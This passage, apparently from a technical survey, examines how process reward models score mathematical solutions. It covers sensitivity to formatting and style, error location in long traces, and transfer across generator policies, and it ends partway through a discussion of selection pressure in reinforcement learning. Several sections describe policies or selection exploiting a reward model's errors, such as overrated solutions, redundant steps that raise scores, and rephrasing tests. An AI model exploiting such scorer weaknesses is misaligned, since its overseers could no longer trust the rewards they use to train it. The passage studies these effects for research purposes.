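Guidance helped the standard models in all 12 comparisons and hurt the reasoning models in eight of nine. In the ninth, R1-Llama-8B gained 17.5 points on OlympiadBench, more than any other policy gained on any benchmark. That gain is an exception to Dontsov and colleagues' conclusion that guidance consistently fails to help reasoning models.

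They suspect that the problem is the exploratory traces rather than reinforcement learning itself, because DeepSeekMath-7B was also trained with reinforcement learning and gained from guidance.

Reasoning models also had less to gain from selection. The share of problems solved at least once in four attempts was on average 12 points higher than single-attempt accuracy for the standard models and 7 points higher for the reasoning models. This gap roughly indicates how much selection could help. Qwen3-8B solved 74% of MATH500 problems in one attempt and 75% in four, so even perfect selection among four solutions would have added only one point.

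Limited room for improvement can explain small gains but not losses. R1-Llama-8B could have gained up to 11 points on MATH500 but lost 4.6. Six of the eight losses are under 3 points, and sampling noise could explain some of them, though probably not the whole pattern.

Other results for reasoning models are less discouraging. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a PRM trained on mathematics to choose among complete programs written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points on three coding benchmarks and stayed the same on a fourth. A majority vote also gained 2 to 5 points on the same three, so only part of the improvement is due to the PRM. Still, a PRM can evidently help somewhat with a reasoning model's output, at least when it ranks finished solutions.

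Park and colleagues' calibration results hint that style affects step scores on hard problems. They used the same PRM as Dontsov and colleagues. On AIME, adding the calibration error to the success rate gives an average PRM score of about 0.55 for R1-Llama-8B and 0.44 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although steps from R1-Llama-8B, the reasoning model, led to slightly fewer right answers. But the two policies also come from different model families, and on MATH500 the average scores roughly follow the success rates.

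### Formatting features inside the PRM

Dontsov and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the PRM. It has 28 layers, and each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, z, which the next layer processes further. A linear probe tries to predict the PRM's final score from z at a single layer:

predicted score = w · z + b

R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors) / (variance of the scores)

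An R² of 1 means the probe predicts every score exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. The probes used 12,000 steps from each policy, with a sixth held out for testing. For standard models, R² started near zero and peaked in the second half of the network. For reasoning models, it was already above 0.6 at the second layer.

Early layers have done little processing beyond individual words and symbols. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the PRM judges reasoning traces by shallow patterns instead of analysing the mathematics. They may be right, but a probe only shows that the score can be predicted from information in the early layers. If a trace contains many remarks like "let me check that", and these always get high scores, a probe can predict much of the variation in scores from the words alone, even if the PRM analyses the remaining steps properly.

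R² also depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose a probe's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 for both reasoning and standard models. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 for reasoning models and 0.11 for standard ones, R² is 0.75 and 0.17 respectively, although the probe is equally accurate on both.

To find out what the PRM responds to, Dontsov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites z as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the standard version, training minimises

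‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where ẑ is the reconstruction of z, fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and λ sets how strongly the training penalises active features. Their version instead fixes the number of active features at about 60 out of 32,768. Researchers can then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they have in common.

At layer 15, Dontsov and colleagues searched for features that were more active on reasoning models' solutions, using

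preference = (mean activation on reasoning models) / (sum of the mean activations on reasoning and standard models)

They kept features with a preference above 0.7, meaning the feature was at least 2.3 times as active on reasoning models' solutions. Fifty features passed this test and a check on held-out comparisons. Ten of them responded to mathematical expressions, terms or the structure of an argument, and the other 40 responded to whitespace, punctuation, special characters and similar formatting.

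This is the source of the claim that 80% of the features respond to formatting. The 80% is 40 out of 50 features, which make up 0.15% of the total. The researchers chose these 50 because they distinguish the two kinds of policy. All seven policies solved problems from the same three benchmarks, so a feature that responds to fractions, for example, would be active on both kinds of solution and would not be chosen. We would expect most of the chosen features to be stylistic, even in a PRM whose scores depended only on the mathematics.

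The experiment shows that the PRM represents differences in formatting, but not that these differences affect its scores. Dontsov and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as direct evidence that the PRM relies on style. A causal test would set the 40 formatting features to zero, recompute the scores and check whether guidance then helps reasoning models. Dontsov and colleagues also studied only one PRM.

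### Rewriting solutions without changing the mathematics

Editing solutions tests the effect of style more directly. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rephrase solutions from ProcessBench or add and remove redundant wording. For the vast majority of solutions, the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a 7B PRM from Skywork changed by less than 0.1.

This is good evidence that ordinary differences in wording have little effect on these two PRMs' scores, including those of the PRM that Dontsov and colleagues studied. However, the edited solutions were still written in textbook style. Turning them into reasoning traces, with false starts and self-checks, would be a much larger change of style.

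Stable scores also don't prove that a PRM is following the mathematics. When Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated questions, the Skywork PRM's score typically fell by about 0.8, but the Qwen PRM's score mostly stayed high.

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested changes to the structure of solutions. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write 5,000 solutions and insert an error into about half of them. They made three kinds of edit: adding steps that restate or verify earlier ones, reordering independent steps, and adding phrases such as "clearly". They kept 4,687 solutions after removing outputs that a program could not parse and edits that reviewers found invalid. The table shows how much each edit reduced the correlation between a verifier's score and the solution's correctness. The last column gives the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10% with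 redundant steps added.

| Verifier | Original correlation | Drop, redundant steps | Drop, new order | Drop, confident phrases | Scores raised by redundant steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 47.6% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 38.8% |
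| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 | 1.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 | – |

Adding confident phrases had little effect on the correlation, as Tiwari and colleagues also found. Adding redundant steps or reordering the steps had larger effects, and PRMs differed in which edit hurt them most. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B could therefore score two generators differently if one restates earlier results more often, while Math-Shepherd would be more sensitive to the order of their steps. RLHFlow's PRM had a low correlation before the edits, so they could not reduce it much.

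The 47.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B may seem to contradict Tiwari and colleagues, who found little effect from verbosity on the same PRM. But a rise of just over 10% takes a score from 0.50 to about 0.56, which is still within their range of 0.1. The two groups also combined the step scores differently. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum for this PRM, whereas Shihab and colleagues base their analysis on the average. If a solution has k steps with an average score r and an editor inserts m steps with an average score r′, then

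change in the average = m / (k + m) × (r′ − r)

If a solution's score is the mean of its step scores, adding four restatements that average 0.95 to eight steps that average 0.70 raises the score by 0.08. If the score is the minimum or the product, the added steps cannot raise it unless they also change the scores of the original steps.

Some of the effect of reordering may be legitimate, because a PRM should score a solution lower if reordering made it invalid. Human reviewers found that 11.3% of the reordered solutions they checked were no longer valid, which would be about 565 of the original 5,000. Shihab and colleagues removed only 313 solutions for all reasons, so some invalid ones probably remained. All the solutions came from one generator, so the experiment measures sensitivity to certain differences in style, but not how large those differences are between real policies.

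### Step boundaries and solution length

When a developer splits solutions at blank lines, the policy's layout also determines what counts as a step. ProcessBench avoids this by using one model to redraw the boundaries for all its generators. If every step scores 0.97 and the developer multiplies the scores, a solution split into four steps gets 0.89, while the same solution split into twenty steps gets 0.54. The PRM might score shorter steps differently, but the product still tends to favour policies that write a few dense paragraphs.

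Boundaries may also help explain why guidance failed for reasoning models. When a procedure chooses among five continuations, a remark such as "let me check that again" may well score higher than steps that make progress, because it contains no mathematical claim that could be wrong. If 20% of a policy's continuations are such remarks, the chance that at least one of the five is a remark is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. If only 2% are, the chance is 10%. Guidance could therefore slow down an exploratory policy by repeatedly selecting empty steps, even if the PRM scored each one correctly. No published test of this explanation seems to exist.

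Exploratory traces are also difficult for a PRM that has learned to reject everything built on a mistake. A reasoning model may try a wrong approach, correct itself and start again. If the PRM keeps giving low scores after the correction, it penalises sound reasoning. The labelling convention would cause this error, so removing the formatting features would not help.

Longer solutions also give a PRM more opportunities to make mistakes. Suppose that it wrongly flags each correct step with probability ε and flags a faulty step with probability d, independently of the other steps. If the first error is at step t, the chance of locating it is

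(1 − ε)^(t − 1) × d

because the PRM must first pass all the earlier steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 95.4% of correct steps on PRMBench and rejects 30.7% of wrong ones. At these rates, it would locate 25% of errors at step 5 but only 3% of errors at step 50. The PRM would still reject nearly all the solutions with an error at step 50, mostly because of false alarms.

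The real decline is probably slower, because false alarms are unlikely to be independent. The formula implies that this PRM would pass only 62% of error-free ten-step solutions, but it passed 83% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench. Song and colleagues found that two other PRMs became more accurate as the error came later, though the solutions they tested were much shorter than a typical reasoning trace.

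Agrawal and colleagues are more concerned about wrong steps that the PRM accepts, which they argue can accumulate over a long solution. Suppose a policy proposes a wrong step 2% of the time, the PRM accepts 69% of these wrong steps, and the policy replaces each rejected step with a correct one. The chance of accepting at least one wrong step is then 13% over ten steps and 75% over a hundred. A reasoning model might correct some of these mistakes later, so these figures may overstate how often its solutions end up wrong.

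### Retrieving similar questions and steps

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) name two kinds of distribution shift in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*. Step OOD (out-of-distribution) comes from another model's way of writing and reasoning, while question OOD comes from new kinds of problem. The exam test by Lightman and colleagues involved only question OOD, since the generator stayed the same. A matching test of step OOD would keep the questions the same and change the generator.

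In Zhu and colleagues' example of step OOD, the solutions differ in method as well as style. The problem gives the sums of pairs of five unknown numbers and asks for the largest number. GPT-4o analysed the sums, a 72B Qwen model set up equations and a 1.5B Qwen model tried out values. Trying out values might be out of distribution for a PRM, however clearly the steps are written.

Their solution, RetrievalPRM, adds worked examples to the PRM's input. It converts the question into a vector that represents its meaning and finds the most similar questions in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd. It then searches the solutions to those questions for steps similar to the one it is judging. The retrieved examples include labels that mark steps as correct or incorrect. Zhu and colleagues trained the PRM on PRM800K and compared four versions on ProcessBench, with F1 scores shown in the table.

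| Retrieved examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Similar steps | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Similar questions | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

Retrieving similar questions raised the average by 5.1 points, and retrieving similar steps raised it by 3.1. Adding similar steps to similar questions gained only another 0.8 points, mostly on Omni-MATH. The large gain from similar questions on GSM8K fits the idea of question OOD (out-of-distribution questions), because PRM800K contains only MATH problems, while the retrieval pool also includes GSM8K problems from Math-Shepherd.

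The evidence for step OOD is weaker because the ProcessBench scores pool all the generators, which hides the effect of any one of them. The retrieved steps also come from the generators behind PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, so they give the PRM no examples of the test generators' style. A labelled example can help with the mathematics whatever its style. If step OOD were the main problem, retrieval should help most with generators whose steps look least like those in PRM800K.

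The gain from similar steps is also about as large as the effect of training details. Zheng and colleagues' PRM scored 56.5 and the version without retrieval scored 59.9, although both have the same base model and training dataset.

### Similar reasoning patterns in selected solutions

PRMs may also prefer certain patterns of reasoning. Chen and colleagues used one PRM trained on mathematics and another trained on code to select solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. To compare solutions, they measured how strongly each weight θᵢ of a reference model F contributed to processing a text:

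Aᵢ = |θᵢ × ∂F/∂θᵢ|

Two texts count as similar if their lists of A values point in similar directions. The similarity between maths and code solutions was 26.75 when PRMs had selected neither set, about 29 when a PRM had selected one, and 30.95 when PRMs had selected both. Chen and colleagues conclude that PRMs prefer solutions with similar underlying patterns.

The experiment compares selected solutions only with other solutions, not with the training data, so it does not test whether the increase reflects a preference for patterns familiar from training. PRMs also tend to select correct solutions, which may resemble each other more than incorrect ones do. Comparing randomly chosen correct solutions from the two subjects would show how much of the increase comes from correctness alone.

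Chen and colleagues also report that responses in which the model rethinks its approach get higher scores, and they illustrate this with a single correct solution. Higher scores for rethinking would show that PRMs do not always penalise an exploratory style, but they could be a problem if PRMs also rewarded rethinking in wrong solutions.

### Training on long reasoning traces

If a PRM has trouble with exploratory traces, one remedy is to include them in its training data. Tan and colleagues did this for Universal-PRM-7B, which had the highest scores in their comparison on both short and long olympiad solutions. But it still scored 14.7 points lower on the long solutions than on the short ones, while the gap for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was 13.5 points. Their training made the PRM better overall but didn't close the gap between the two groups of generators.

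ReasonFlux-PRM is another attempt, designed to score reasoning traces as well as the final responses that follow them. Its 7B version located fewer first errors on Hard2Verify than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but this is weak evidence about whether training on traces works, because the benchmark consists of short, finished proofs. A better test would have both PRMs score the same reasoning traces twice, once as written and once after an editor rewrote them as textbook solutions with the same mathematics and errors. If training on traces works as intended, ReasonFlux-PRM's scores should change less between the two versions than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's, and it should locate more of the errors in the original traces.

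## Whether a PRM trained on one model's solutions can select among another's

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so a PRM that is sensitive to style or poorly calibrated may still select well. Whether a PRM trained on one model's solutions can select among another's is therefore a separate question from whether it can find the second model's errors.

### The transfer experiment

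To test whether a PRM transfers between models, a researcher trains it on model A's solutions, uses it for best-of-N selection among model B's solutions, and compares the resulting accuracy with three baselines. B's accuracy on a single attempt shows whether the PRM helps at all. A majority vote, which returns the most common final answer among the same N solutions, shows whether the PRM improves on a method that needs no verifier. A PRM trained on B's own solutions shows how much accuracy is lost by training on A's instead, provided that both PRMs use the same base model, problems, labelling method and amount of data.

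The results in this table are invented, with N = 64.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 30% | 80% |
| Majority vote | 42% | 84% |
| Selected by the PRM trained on A | 55% | 84% |
| Selected by the PRM trained on B | 50% | 86% |
| At least one right answer in 64 attempts | 80% | 90% |

The PRM trained on A adds 25 points to A's accuracy and only 4 to B's. But even a perfect selector could add only 50 points for A and 10 for B, because it cannot choose a right answer that the policy never wrote. A fairer measure takes this limit into account:

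share of available gain = (selected − single attempt) / (best possible − single attempt)

The best possible accuracy is the share of problems with at least one right answer among the N solutions. Choosing at random scores zero on average, and a PRM that does worse than random gets a negative score. The PRM trained on A captures 25/50 = 50% of the available gain on A and 4/10 = 40% on B. Its raw gain is 84% smaller on B than on A, but its share of the available gain is only a fifth smaller.

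This PRM would still be useless for B in practice, since a majority vote reaches the same 84%. The PRM trained on B's solutions captures 60% of the available gain on B, so training on the other model's solutions reduced that share by 20 percentage points.

### Why raw gains mislead

The room for gain depends on how varied a policy's answers are as well as how often they are right. If p(x) is the policy's chance of solving problem x, then

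best possible accuracy = the average over problems of 1 − (1 − p(x))^N

Suppose two policies both have a single-attempt accuracy of 50%. One has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so a perfect selector choosing among 64 attempts per problem would reach almost 100%. The other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so no PRM could raise its accuracy above 50%.

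*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) applies best-of-N, with N up to 32, to four successive policies on agent tasks. Success rises significantly with N for the two earlier policies, but gains are limited for the two later ones. The success rates alone don't show whether the PRM was worse at judging the later policies or those policies had less room to improve.

When the best possible accuracy is only two points above the single-attempt accuracy, a one-point error in the selected accuracy changes the share of available gain by 50 percentage points. The share also depends on how many wrong solutions appear alongside the right ones. If each wrong solution has a 2% chance of outscoring the only right one, the PRM selects the right one 82% of the time when there are 10 wrong solutions, but only 28% of the time when there are 63. The most reliable comparison is therefore between two PRMs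 that choose from the same solutions.

Many papers don't report the best possible accuracy. Using 100% in its place gives the share of errors removed:

share of errors removed = (selected − single attempt) / (100% − single attempt)

When selection helps, this is a lower limit on the share of available gain.

### PRM800K and PaLM 2

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave an early report of failed transfer in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They wanted a PRM to select among solutions to MATH problems by Google's PaLM 2, and first trained one on PRM800K, whose solutions came from a model derived from GPT-4. They found the data "largely ineffective" because even plain best-of-N selection easily exploited the PRM, picking solutions that it overrated. They suspected a distribution shift between the two models' solutions.

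Snell and colleagues gave no figures for this failure and did not test their explanation. They switched to Monte Carlo labels based on PaLM 2's own completions, and the resulting PRM consistently beat an outcome reward model. But the switch changed both the generator and the type of label, from human judgments of correctness to estimates of success, so either change could explain the improvement.

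Later results suggest that a PRM trained on PRM800K can select among other models' solutions. In the Qwen team's best-of-8 test with a Qwen policy, such a PRM scored within about a point of PRMs trained on Qwen models' solutions. The change of generator probably hurt selection little, if at all, although the training labels also differed.

PRM800K has another limitation for newer policies. Its labels stop at the first error, so a PRM trained on it sees no labelled examples of a solution that recovers. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, address this by estimating two probabilities for each step: α, that it breaks a valid argument, and β, that it repairs a faulty one. If g is the probability that the argument is valid, then

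new g = g × (1 − α) + (1 − g) × β

Suppose an error has lowered g to 0.10, and the policy then corrects it in a step with α = 0.05 and β = 0.80. This raises g to 0.815, but a PRM that treated everything after an error as wrong would still give a low score.

Gan and colleagues trained this PRM on a fifth of PRM800K and on solutions labelled only for their outcome, at a ratio of one to three. They report that it consistently beat other PRMs at search and selection, beating Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% in beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step. Human labels on an OpenAI model's solutions are evidently still somewhat useful for other policies, but the outcome labels may account for much of this result.

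### From weaker generators to stronger policies

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, came closer to the full transfer experiment. They had two models, Mistral-MetaMath-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, each write 15 solutions per problem and generate 16 completions from each step. They then trained separate PRMs on each model's data, starting from Llama-3.1-8B each time.

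Their own labelling method falls between soft and hard Monte Carlo labels. If a share p of the completions from a step succeeds, the label is

(1/η) × ln(1 + p × (e^η − 1))

With p = 0.25, the label is 0.48 at η = 2 and 0.86 at η = 10. It approaches the soft label of 0.25 as η approaches zero and the hard label of 1 as η grows.

The table shows best-of-64 results for PRMs with these labels. We calculated the last column from the published accuracies.

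| Training generator | Policy | Benchmark | Single attempt | Selected | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath | same | GSM8K | 78.1% | 89.5% | 11.4 | 52% |
| DeepSeek-Instruct | same | GSM8K | 82.0% | 90.0% | 8.0 | 44% |
| Mistral-MetaMath | DeepSeek-RL | GSM8K | 88.2% | 90.7% | 2.5 | 21% |
| Mistral-MetaMath | same | MATH500 | 29.4% | 41.3% | 11.9 | 17% |
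| DeepSeek-Instruct | same | MATH500 | 42.8% | 53.5% | 10.7 | 19% |
| Mistral-MetaMath | DeepSeek-RL | MATH500 | 51.0% | 57.0% | 6.0 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-Instruct | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | MATH500 | 66.2% | 70.4% | 4.2 | 12% |

Selecting solutions with each transferred PRM gave higher accuracy than a single attempt, but the gains were smaller than when the PRMs selected among solutions from the models that wrote their training data. The stronger policies made fewer errors on a single attempt, and the transferred PRMs also eliminated a smaller share of those errors.

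Less varied solutions from DeepSeek-RL could explain the difference on MATH500. If Mistral-MetaMath solved 80% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, the PRM captured 24% of the available gain. It would have captured the same share for DeepSeek-RL if that policy solved about 76% of the problems at least once. DeepSeek-RL, the stronger policy, would then have a slightly lower best possible accuracy than Mistral-MetaMath, which could happen if reinforcement learning had made its solutions more alike.

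This explanation is less convincing on GSM8K. If Mistral-MetaMath solved 98% of the problems at least once, equal shares would require DeepSeek-RL to solve only about 93%. So the transferred PRM was probably a worse selector on GSM8K. But the problems that DeepSeek-RL still got wrong were probably harder, and a PRM trained on DeepSeek-RL's own solutions might also have struggled with them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not train one. They also left out majority voting, which might have produced some of the gains without a PRM.

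The PRM's training labels may reflect what the weaker model could finish, not what a stronger policy could. This mismatch causes calibration errors, but it harms selection only if it affects some solutions more than others. For example, the PRM might underrate a correct solution that uses an advanced theorem and prefer an incorrect one that uses methods the weaker model can handle.

An outcome reward model trained on the same Mistral-MetaMath data transferred worse than the PRM. On GSM8K, it raised Mistral-MetaMath's accuracy to 88.1%, only 1.4 points below the PRM. Selecting among DeepSeek-RL's solutions, it also reached 88.1%, but this was just below DeepSeek-RL's single-attempt accuracy. Scoring each step may therefore make a verifier less dependent on the generator, though this is only one pair of models.

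More attempts did not always help the transferred PRMs. For OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, the accuracy of the selected answers was 70.5% with 16 attempts and 70.4% with 64. The best possible accuracy cannot fall with more attempts and usually rises, so the PRM probably achieved a smaller share of the possible gain. A larger sample contains more right answers but also more wrong ones that the PRM might overrate.

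A PRM can also plateau on solutions from the model it was trained on. A smaller PRM, built on Llama-3.2-1B and trained on Mistral-MetaMath's solutions, reached 37.0% on that model's MATH500 solutions with 16 attempts and 36.3% with 64. A plateau on another model's solutions may therefore be due to the PRM's general weakness rather than the change of model.

### Results for ten policies

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested a wider range of policies and PRMs. They used seven existing PRMs from four projects (Math-Shepherd, RLHFlow, Skywork and Qwen) with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 policies. They compared best-of-N with two search methods in which the PRM scores each step as the policy writes it. The next table gives MATH500 accuracy for ten policies, each with the method that worked best for it. We calculated the last two columns.

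| Policy | Single attempt | Majority vote | Best PRM method | Gain over single attempt (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 40.2 | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.4% | 58.4% | 78.2% | 36.8 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% | 30.8 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% | 44.8 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% | 31.2 | 68% |
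| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 23.6 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 14.2 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.2% | 85.6% | 91.0% | 10.8 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 8.2 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 8.0 | 49% |

Liu, Gao and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as the policy gets stronger. The gain in raw points does shrink, from 44.8 for the 0.5B Qwen policy to 8.0 for the 72B one. The share of errors removed varies much less, from 47% to 68%, and falls clearly only for the largest policies. Most of the difference in raw gains is therefore due to how many errors each policy made to begin with.

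Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have similar single-attempt accuracies. The best methods removed 61% of Llama's errors and 68% of Qwen's. The PRMs might work slightly better on Qwen solutions, but with 500 problems, the difference could be sampling noise. Choosing the best method separately for each policy also makes all the results somewhat better than a developer should expect.

The choice of PRM clearly affected the results. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best method reached 88.0% with a 7B PRM and 91.0% with a 72B one. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, search with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs did worse than a majority vote, while search with the Skywork and Qwen PRMs improved significantly as the number of attempts grew.

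Liu, Gao and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that PRMs have difficulty generalising across policies. However, the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs did badly with both policies that the researchers examined in detail, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, while the Qwen PRMs and the larger Skywork PRM did well with both. A general difference in quality would explain this pattern at least as well as a mismatch with particular policies. Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow both used Monte Carlo labels, and their PRMs also scored low on ProcessBench.

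When a PRM transfers badly, it seems to do more harm in search than in best-of-N. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, best-of-N usually beat the search methods, while the Skywork and Qwen PRMs worked better with search. A bad score can lead either method to choose the wrong finished solution, but it can also make search discard a correct solution before the policy finishes it.

A PRM can also guide search well but add little to the final choice of solution. In one comparison on MATH500, choosing the solution that Skywork-PRM-7B scored highest gave 83.0% to 85.8% accuracy, depending on how the researchers combined the step scores. A majority vote over the same solutions gave 86.8%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, choosing the highest-scoring solution gave 87.4% to 87.8%, about the same as the majority vote's 87.6%.

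### How the training generator affects selection

The two RLHFlow PRMs show the training generator's influence more directly. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but one was trained on solutions by a Mistral model and the other on solutions by DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. The Mistral solutions averaged 237 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), and the DeepSeek solutions averaged 333. When the two PRMs guided the same policy with the same number of attempts, search with the PRM trained on DeepSeek data consistently produced longer solutions, with nearly twice as many tokens.

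Liu, Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. With the PRM trained on Mistral data, the search ended after 890 tokens with the answer 660, which is wrong because it contains a 6. The PRM had scored the step that introduced 660 at 0.87. With the PRM trained on DeepSeek data, the policy tried one candidate after another and reached the right answer, 2220, after 2,419 tokens. Each PRM scored the final answer from its own search at 0.81.

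One example cannot show which PRM is better, and the training solutions differed in more than length. But the token counts suggest that a PRM can pass on traits of its training generator's solutions, such as length, to another policy's output. Longer solutions would help a policy that needs to write more to solve a problem, but would otherwise waste computation.

### Whether the ranking of PRMs changes

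If changing the policy affected all PRMs equally, a developer could choose the best one from results on any policy. That would fail in the invented experiment, because each PRM outperforms the other on the policy whose solutions it was trained on. Few published studies test whether PRM rankings reverse in this way.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the same four verifiers on two policies. The table gives the best-of-64 results for the versions trained on Mistral-MetaMath's solutions.

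| Verifier | GSM8K, Mistral-MetaMath | GSM8K, DeepSeek-RL | MATH500, Mistral-MetaMath | MATH500, DeepSeek-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, their labels | 89.5% | 90.7% | 41.3% | 57.0% |
| PRM, hard labels | 89.1% | 89.8% | 40.1% | 55.6% |
| PRM, soft labels | 88.9% | 90.5% | 39.7% | 55.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 88.1% | 88.1% | 39.3% | 53.4% |

The order is the same on MATH500. On GSM8K, the PRM with hard labels is 0.2 points ahead of the one with soft labels when Mistral-MetaMath writes the solutions, but 0.6 points behind when DeepSeek-RL does. The larger difference is about eight problems out of 1,319.

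Noise could easily cause this reversal. When two PRMs choose from the same solutions, their accuracies differ only because of problems on which one chooses a right answer and the other a wrong one. If there are d such problems out of n, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about

1.96 × √d / n

If the PRMs disagreed in this way on 5% of GSM8K problems, the margin of error would be 1.2 points for one policy and about 1.7 points for the change between two policies. The observed change of 0.8 points is smaller than either. Two equally good PRMs would swap ranks between policies half of the time, so a large table with several policies will almost certainly contain some reversals due to chance.

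Skywork-PRM-1.5B may be another example of a reversal, doing well with solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and badly with those from Qwen2.5-7B. Liu, Gao and colleagues list the Skywork PRMs among those that improved with more attempts for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, they name only the 7B version of Skywork and describe the results of the remaining PRMs as poor. They plotted the results for each pair without listing the values, so the size of the change is unclear.

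Other results from the same experiments point towards a fairly stable order. Across PRMs, accuracy on MATH rose with the ability to detect faulty steps, following the fitted curve

accuracy = 7.66 × log(detection score) + 44.31

If the logarithm is natural, doubling the detection score is associated with about 5 more points of accuracy. A much better PRM would then usually still outperform a worse one despite a modest mismatch with the policy, but such a mismatch could reverse the ranking of PRMs of similar quality.

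Reversals seem more likely when policies differ greatly in style. In Tan and colleagues' test of error detection, Skywork-PRM-7B and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B swapped ranks between short solutions and long reasoning traces, by far more than noise could explain. The survey by Liu and colleagues also lists changes in reasoning format, subject and difficulty as shifts that make reward models less accurate.

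*SCAN* is suited to finding reversals because it had every PRM choose from the same eight solutions per problem and ran the test with both a Qwen policy and a Llama policy. With 500 problems and two PRMs that disagree on 10% of them, such a test could detect a difference of about 4 points between the PRMs, but good PRMs often differ by less.

### The lineage of whole-response reward models

A PRM's base model might matter as well as its training solutions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this for reward models that score whole responses, though not for PRMs. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must give its highest score to the one good response out of four. The 1,865 prompts cover mathematics, factual accuracy, safety and other subjects, and the responses come from 20 models and some human writers.

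Scores on this benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-N results. They were a less reliable guide to results from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Malik and colleagues found that these results could get much worse if the reward model and the policy were not built from the same line of models. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was therefore not always the best choice for this training.

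This need not conflict with the concern that a verifier from the policy's own family will miss the errors they share, because the two findings concern different uses. Shared blind spots affect whether a verifier detects errors in existing solutions, whereas reinforcement learning also changes the solutions. To select among solutions, a PRM evidently doesn't need to come from the policy's model family. The Qwen and Skywork PRMs in Liu, Gao and colleagues' experiments all started from Qwen models, and they worked well with a Llama policy.

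## What happens to accuracy while the policy is being trained

In reinforcement learning, the PRM's scores change the policy, which doesn't happen when the PRM is only used to select among the policy's solutions. The policy writes solutions, the PRM scores their steps, and an update makes high-scoring steps more likely. The updated policy then writes the next solutions, and a training run can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. The PRM's reported accuracy stays the same throughout because the test set doesn't change.

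In *RLAnything*, for example, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to operate a computer while keeping its reward model fixed. The policy's success rate on familiar tasks rose from 40.4% to 48.3%, but the paper lists the reward model's step accuracy as 86.0% both before and after. That figure could not have changed, because the reward model was fixed and the test used attempts by the original policy.

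### Ordinary drift and selection pressure

Any useful reward would lead a policy to make fewer mistakes, and may also change its style. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model learning to play a text game quickly began to write more reasoning before each action. These changes can affect a PRM's accuracy, since verifiers tend to miss more of a stronger generator's errors.

Selection pressure comes from the PRM's own mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues explain it with a standard result for training that rewards high scores and penalises departures from the starting policy. The ideal end point is

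new probability of a step = old probability × exp(score / β) / Z

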